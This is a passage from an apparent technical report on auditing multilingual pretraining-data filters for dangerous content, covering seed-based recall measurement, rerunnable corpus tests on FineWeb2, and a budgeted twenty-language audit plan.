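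A labelled test set measures only the classifier, while seeds also reveal when text extraction garbles a document or the language identifier sends it to the wrong filter. Recording each step lets the developer measure *q* (correct routing) and *s* (the filter's recall) separately and know which to improve.

The developer should calculate recall separately for each language. If a filter catches 95% of seeds in 19 languages and 20% in the twentieth, average recall is still 91%.

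A filter's threshold also needs a recall target, because the threshold with the best F1 score can still miss many documents. *DETER* (2026) reports that in an experiment on suppressing medical knowledge, that threshold would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. The team instead removed the highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of all tokens, which caught 99% of medical documents at a precision of 45%.

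Planting known harmful documents in several languages would also show how many of them a low-compute first stage, such as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, misses and so never passes to a classifier.

### Whether audits can scale

The strongest practical objection to such auditing is the amount of work. An audit like the Slovak one for each language-script pair in FineWeb2 would need about 476,000 human labels, and many languages have few available readers. The next crawl would then bring defects that the audit did not cover.

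Šuppa and colleagues reply that an audit should produce tests that can be rerun without people or a language model. Their tests check all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds. Classifying every document with the same model would cost about $90,000 per pass, or about $12,000 at the model's basic token prices. The comparison favours the tests because they reuse metadata that earlier programs had already computed, but the cost difference is still very large.

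Tests need to be repeated because a corpus's defects change from crawl to crawl. The team found that the content farm made up 0.74% of the older crawls and 15.9% of the eight newest, while adult spam fell from 0.53% to 0.06%. Someone auditing the corpus in 2021 would have missed its largest defect and flagged adult spam, which was declining.

Each of the seven tests raises an alarm if its share of documents exceeds 1.2 times the original figure. That limit suits a whole corpus, but a single crawl varies much more, and each test would have raised an alarm on its worst crawl. A developer who reruns the tests on every crawl therefore needs wider limits or someone to check the alarms.

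Reusable tests also depend on the metadata a developer keeps. FineWeb2's original Slovak release lacks columns that five of the seven tests need, which another team added later. The test program reports these five tests as unmeasurable. If it treated a missing column as zero matches, they would all appear to pass. Keeping every identifier's raw labels and scores, the removed documents and the version of each tool takes storage, but without them nobody can repeat an audit or find out when an error began. Developers also need unique document numbers, because deleting by number could otherwise remove the wrong text. In the Slovak corpus, thirteen numbers each belong to two different texts.

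The reply answers only part of the objection. Tests make it easy to check again for a known defect, but they don't find new ones, and a spammer can escape a test for web addresses by moving to another host. The first audit also requires someone who knows the language. But only 203 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script combinations have at least 10,000 documents. Auditing those on the scale of the Slovak audit would take about 52,000 labels, and readers could check a large part of many of the others directly. Some tests don't need a speaker of the language. The test for impossible language scores, for example, worked unchanged in every language the team tried.

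### An audit plan for twenty languages

Suppose a developer filters dangerous text in twenty languages and has $25,000 for the audit. If speakers of those languages earn $30 an hour and need two minutes per document, each reading costs $1, so the budget covers 25,000 readings. At the Slovak audit's prices, having a model read a low-score sample and a random sample in all twenty languages would cost about $45, and running an agent once in each would cost about $50. The figures for speakers are invented, but the proportions should hold more widely because people cost far more than models here.

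The developer should first save the raw labels, the discarded text and the tool versions. Next, a model reads the two cheap samples in each language and proposes tests, supplemented by an agent run. The speakers then read 1,000 documents per language.

| Documents to read | Per language | What they reveal | Support |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Seeds, checked before planting | 300 | Recall of routing and of the harm filter | Reasoned proposal |
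| Random documents from the corpus | 200 | Common errors of any kind | Measured in many languages |
| Documents with low scores or conflicting labels | 150 | Wrong languages and junk | Measured in Slovak |
| Documents that the new tests select | 100 | Whether each test works | Measured in Slovak |
| Discarded documents that match a word list | 100 | Genuine text lost to filters | Measured for Creoles |
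| Documents that the harm filter removed | 100 | The filter's precision | Measured, mostly in English |
| Kept documents just below the harm filter's threshold | 50 | Near misses | Reasoned proposal |

"Measured" means that researchers have counted the errors a step finds. No experiment has shown that any of these steps makes the finished model safer.

Seeds take the largest share of the budget because random reading rarely finds very rare text. If 1 document in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including one. A developer with half the budget should cut the other rows first, but keep at least 100 random documents per language to catch gross defects.

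The results also show which stage to repair first. Suppose 240 of the 300 Swahili seeds reach the Swahili filter, which catches 216 of them, for an overall recall of 72%. A perfect filter would raise recall to 80%, but perfect routing would raise it to 90%, so the developer should start with routing. The developer could send every document with a doubtful language label through several filters, or through one multilingual classifier, and then run the seeds again. About 100 of the seeds should be kept out of this tuning and used to measure final recall, so that the pipeline isn't tested on documents it was adjusted to catch.

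That leaves 5,000 readings. The developer should run all twenty filters on text labelled as a language outside the twenty, since misfiled English or Russian pages could otherwise escape filtering, and then use 1,000 readings on that text. Another 3,000 cover 50 new random documents per language in each of the next three crawls, alongside the saved tests and seeds. The last 1,000 are for investigating alarms. If a test raises an alarm, or seed recall drops in some language, the developer should hold back that language's new text until a speaker has looked at it.
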